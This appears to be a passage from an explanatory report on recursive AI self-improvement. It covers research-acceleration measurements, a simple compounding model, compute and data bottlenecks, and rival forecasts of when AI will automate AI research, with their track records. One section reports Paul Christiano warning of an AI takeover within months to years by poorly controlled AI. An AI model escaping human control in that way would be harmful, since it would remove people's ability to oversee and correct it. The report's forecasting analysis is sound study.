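The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows with time. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, while a model scores 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. The model has a compute multiplier of 2 because it reaches the expert's final score in half the time, but its own final score is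 only 10% better. These savings are valuable, but they do not mean that the quality of AI research is doubling every three months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, and none used a component missing from the published literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so the test gives no evidence that people are more inventive under these conditions. But the experts were better at judging results. The strongest measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

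### A simple model of compounding

A faster pace does not necessarily keep getting faster. Whether it does depends on a race between two effects: better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. A simple model compares them:

A = I^r

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can do with a fixed amount of hardware. Let I be all the research done so far, and let r measure how effectively research improves A. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to A.

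- Doubling A requires the total amount of research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
- Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one.
- By then, AI does research twice as fast.
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much and takes 1.19 times as long. This example shows how the difference builds up over many doublings if the first takes 12 months.

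| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

AI keeps improving in every column, but the improvement speeds up only if r is greater than 1. With r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about nine years, which is impossible because software can only do so much on fixed hardware. At some point, r would have to fall. The model also assumes full automation, which no company has reached. While people still do part of the work, doubling A does not double the amount of research.

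METR's measurement does not show which column applies. Its main analysis fits one steady pace before October 2025 and a faster steady pace afterwards, not a pace that keeps rising. Cotra argues that even a steady faster pace requires AI's contribution to grow, because discoveries get harder to find and the number of human researchers rises no faster than before. The argument is reasonable but relies on the model's assumptions rather than direct measurement.

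### What is the value of r?

Estimates of r come mostly from the history of human-written software. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the one before, and at 3.6 it would take 0.6 times as long, so the evidence does not settle whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

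Companies hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed to a field's software progress. An estimate that credits the researchers with all of that progress will be too high for a future in which only the number of AI researchers grows.

TasteVal provides more recent but indirect evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put its trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the estimated probability that better choice of experiments alone would make progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the ability to choose experiments improves as quickly in real frontier research as on their small tasks.

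### Would experiment compute limit the feedback?

Sceptics argue that a company with millions of AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. If this limit means that doubling A multiplies the amount of research by only 2^0.55, then under Kwa's formula each new doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, that is 1.22 times as long, so progress slows down, whereas the figure would be 0.89 if research doubled along with A. Progress would accelerate only if r were above about 1.8.

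The usual reply is that better software also makes experiments need less computing power. If A doubles and each useful experiment then needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both parts of the research input have then doubled, and the ratio returns to 0.89. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments remain useful. Efficiency gains relieve the shortage of computing power if researchers can test ideas on small models, but not if they have to use models as large as the latest ones and those keep growing.

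The speedup also depends on how easily more thinking can replace more experiments. Suppose the two matter equally at first, and AI makes researchers work 100 times as fast while compute stays fixed. Under a formula like Kwa's with equal exponents, research becomes 10 times as fast. If the two are harder to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research becomes 1.98 times as fast and can never reach 2 times, however fast the researchers become.

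Past data have not resolved this. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied spending on researchers and compute at four AI companies. In one analysis, researchers and compute were easy to substitute for each other. In another, which took into account that frontier experiments grow as models do, substitution was almost impossible. With so few companies and years of data, the answer depended on the setup of the analysis.

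TasteVal partly supports the optimists, since a model that reaches the same result with less than half the compute has replaced some experiments with better choices. But its tasks needed only one GPU, so it doesn't show whether this works on training runs that use many thousands. The supply of chips can also grow. Kwa notes that AI companies' compute is roughly tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year, even without any help from AI.

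Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown at Anthropic. However, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how closely METR could examine them.

### Data and work that is hard to check

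Training data could also become a bottleneck, especially for skills that people rarely write down. AI can produce some of the missing data, as in SEAL, where a model wrote its own study material. But the model still needed questions with known answers to learn which material was useful. Generating more text is easier than checking whether it teaches the right thing, which may require people or costly experiments.

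The same problem affects research itself. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, where a program can grade the answer. Much of AI research instead involves decisions such as which problem is worth months of work, and whether a result on a small model will hold on a large one. If AI improves more slowly at these decisions, they will take up a growing share of the time and limit the overall speedup, just as the rest of Gemini's training limited the value of one faster routine.

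Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this objection by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks, so that models had to build their own measures of progress. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Unclear goals therefore seem to roughly halve the multiplier, although neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. Opus 5.0 was still more than nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5, about the same ratio as before. This suggests that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to somewhat vaguer ones, at least when a correct score exists and the model only has to guess what it measures.

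## When do forecasters expect self-improving AI, and how reliable are they?

By late 2026, some well-known forecasters expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. Others expected this several years later, and sceptics argued that the evidence for 2027 was weak. They disagreed partly because they were predicting the dates of different events.

### What the forecasts date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses four main milestones, most of which appear in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

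| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work |
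| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

With an AC, people could still choose the experiments. A SAR also needs research taste (the ability to choose and interpret experiments), which TasteVal tested. TED-AI would also have to match the best lawyers, doctors and managers.

None of these milestones requires a network that edits its own weights. A company could reach SAR with frozen models that write code, run experiments and train a separate successor by gradient descent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic gave no date for recursive self-improvement, but wrote that it was not inevitable and could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

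Changing the definition can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Forecasts about self-modifying methods are rarer. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune argued that the fastest route to general AI might be to automate the search for it, because learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning. His proposed "AI-generating algorithms" would need to learn architectures and learning rules, and generate training environments automatically.

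So far, designing AI by hand has been faster than Clune's route. The strongest models descend from the transformer, which people designed, and there is no public evidence that a company has trained one of these models with a learned optimizer or a discovered reinforcement-learning rule. DiscoRL is a partial success for Clune's route, but people chose its training environments.

Clune argued about which route would win without setting a deadline, so he could still be right. Language models have also blurred the distinction between the routes. People designed and trained the models inside the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, both of which Clune co-authored, but those models now carry out the kind of automated search he had in mind.

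### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that automates its own research, with superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, though readers often took 2027 as the date they expected. For example, a forecaster who gives 20% to 2027, 10% to earlier years and 15% to 2028 still puts more than half of the probability after 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

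The group has since changed its estimates several times. The table gives median dates from Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. These dates are for an Automated Coder unless the table names another milestone.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone) | |
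| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways to measure progress |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December model puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The change came more from better modelling than from new evidence. The main modelling change was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding.

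That model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That judgement removed about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brought the forecast date forward by roughly six months.

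### The August method

Nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates work as follows:

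- AI makes coding 2 times as fast, so the extra speed is 1.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or an extra speed of 19.
- Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings.
- At five months each, that is 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to spring 2029, and 1.04 would move it to spring 2030. By contrast, the uplift reported in staff surveys at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of only two months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

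The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue independently gave almost the same date, but the three estimates were not fully independent because the same person chose the uncertain numbers in all of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

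### Why the August model missed the acceleration

METR's November estimates were that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and that about 80% of the increase was due to AI, which implies that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of an acceleration this large by November had been less than 4%.

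A rough calculation, partly based on Cotra's assumptions, shows why. An uplift of 2 in August, with a five-month doubling time, grows to about 2.5 by November. If coding takes up half of researchers' time and the other half goes no faster, they work about 1.4 times as fast overall. Experiments also need computing power, and better software supplies only about half of all progress, so the overall pace rises by about 10%. A 70% rise would require researchers to work nearly six times as fast. The real model is more complicated, but its inputs were far from METR's estimate.

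Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues checked their numbers and the model's structure for errors but reached no firm conclusion. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3. With the same 80% share, that pace would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which would be much less surprising.

### The November extrapolations

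Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate largely at face value and extended recent trends in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
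| Uplift per point | The extra research speed gained with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. In Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the naive extrapolation also leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

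All the November forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Lifland had given an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027.

The earliest date in the table deserves the least trust. The filter would keep fewer than 400 of the 10,000 simulated futures, those with unusually extreme settings. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because its structure is wrong, selecting its most extreme runs does not correct that structure. Lifland and colleagues also found that the date moved later when they required the runs to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May.

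METR's estimate, the staff polls and the automation levels all describe Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among separate sources would be. The research-taste method is more persuasive because it does not depend on progress continuing to accelerate. But it assumes that the recent pace will last and that the forecasters know roughly how much further AI has to go.

### Kwa's slower model

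The METR researcher Thomas Kwa set out a simpler model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and two main equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles effective human labour and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly discoveries get harder to make. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve, E is the effective compute (C times S) at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation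 rises after that.

Kwa's middle values give a sense of the timescale:

- AI could do about 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026.
- Reaching 99% takes roughly 2 million times as much effective compute.
- Software improves 5-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold.
- At that rate, reaching 99% takes about 5.7 years, until the second half of 2031.

In the full model, compute growth slows after 2029 and discoveries get harder, while automation speeds up research. Kwa gives the median date for 99% automation as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

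In this model, 99% automation makes labour go 100 times as far but, with a typical α of about 0.21, speeds up research only about 2.6 times. Compute growth matters more, since a year of it nearly doubles research output. The forecast date depends little on how Kwa weights labour and compute, because both grow quickly, labour through automation and compute through new chips.

Kwa made the model conservative on purpose. It assumes that AI never automates every task and that automated work cannot substitute for the remaining tasks, and it does not treat research taste separately. The project took about 15 hours, and Kwa did not put much weight on the exact dates. But Kwa thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

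The same arithmetic implies that AI would be making researchers about 2.3 times as productive by November 2026, which is close to Kwa's later estimates of about two to three times for Anthropic. The acceleration that surprised the AI Futures Project therefore need not contradict Kwa's model, because METR's figure for overall progress and Kwa's figure for researchers' output are based on different evidence.

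### Christiano's warning and OpenAI's deadlines

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, issued some of the most alarming warnings of November 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, *Forbes Australia* reported. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on a podcast that month, he said very rapid progress was close and AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

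These statements are about when AI might take over, not when it will reach a research milestone. A takeover requires AI to be both capable enough and poorly enough controlled, so Christiano could be right about the pace of progress even if no takeover happens. A forecast of "high risk" is also hard to score without a probability. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the concern, put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

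In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set public deadlines, predicting an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had met the first deadline, and it left the 2028 date unchanged. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

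This counts as a successful prediction, but OpenAI set the target, defined it and judged the result. The target was also modest compared with SAR. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes a system that lets researchers run several tasks at once, while people still decide what needs doing. The 2028 target will be a harder test, especially if OpenAI does not say beforehand what an "AI researcher" must do without people.

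### Reasons to expect a later date

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) was the most direct challenge to the 2027 forecasts. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with what people inferred from them.

One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual level, one model implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast without more help from AI.

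Tadepalli also doubts the self-reported speed-ups. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the same model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Asking researchers what they would sacrifice is useful, but this comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli also expects the true speed-up to be higher.

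The other main objection is that SAR might not lead quickly to TED-AI, because progress in law or medicine may require data that AI researchers cannot generate inside a company. METR's report is about automating AI research, so it does not help settle this. The objection weakens the 35% to 65% estimate for TED-AI but does not affect the SAR forecast.

The futurist Ramez Naam compared forecasts with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses extrapolated METR scores to estimate the best model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, at 26.7 hours on September 1 with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, so the estimate for real work is about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on METR's tasks and in real work, the gap was 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

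A 12-minute horizon is consistent with OpenAI's announcement about tasks lasting several days, because an agent can complete some long tasks and still fail too many short ones to reach 80% success. Real work also includes vague or impossible requests, which lower the measured horizon, although Naam does not think this is enough to justify the forecasts. For SAR, reliability on messy work matters more than success on selected tasks, so Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolations of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

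Naam argued earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that the feedback from AI to AI research would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Like the optimistic estimates, this one depends on the uncertain returns to research, and Naam acknowledged that it could be wrong.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organizations will determine how quickly its effects arrive. A hospital, for example, must check a new system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, however fast the next model arrives. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a program can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will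 lead to superintelligence.

Their argument is compatible with SAR in 2027, because an AI company can change its own research faster than a hospital can change its care. But it is a reason not to assume that everything else would follow within months.

### How good is the track record?

Most forecasts of AI capabilities in recent years have underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, as advances they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

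Similarly, Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a forecast she made in January 2026 already looked much too low in March.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
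| METR time horizon at 50% reliability (Cotra) | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February 2026; Cotra then expected over 100 by the end of the year |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026 |

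The time horizons are less precise than they look. METR's tests had become so easy for the best models that the 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view, and it means that when models beat forecasts on tests, other developments will not necessarily come sooner than forecast.

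Older models made the same kind of error. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and reached a median of about 2050 for human-level AI. Davidson's 2023 version added feedback from automated research, which made the date ten years earlier. Even the later version now looks slow, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both models were close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about 4 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

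*AI 2027* has been more accurate than most forecasts, although it predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

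Such grades depend on which predictions they include and what baseline they use. METR's time horizon was on track against the trajectory the forecasters' model actually implied, but grew at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of research, the quantity that matters most for self-improvement, was at only 17% of its predicted level, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the overall grade. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the speed-up was five months ahead of the story. Some of that change may reflect real acceleration, but it also shows how hard the speed-up is to measure.

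Forecasters have also revised in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) lowered the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, and a forecaster who always revised in the same direction would be easy to improve on. The size of the changes is more worrying, because a median that moves by years because of a new model, and then by years again because of one report, should have had a wider range around it from the start.

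A missed date may not show who was right, either. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. A slowdown is a real possibility. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If SAR does not arrive in 2027, the forecasters may have misjudged the technology, or companies may have held it back. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the kind of internal data that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.
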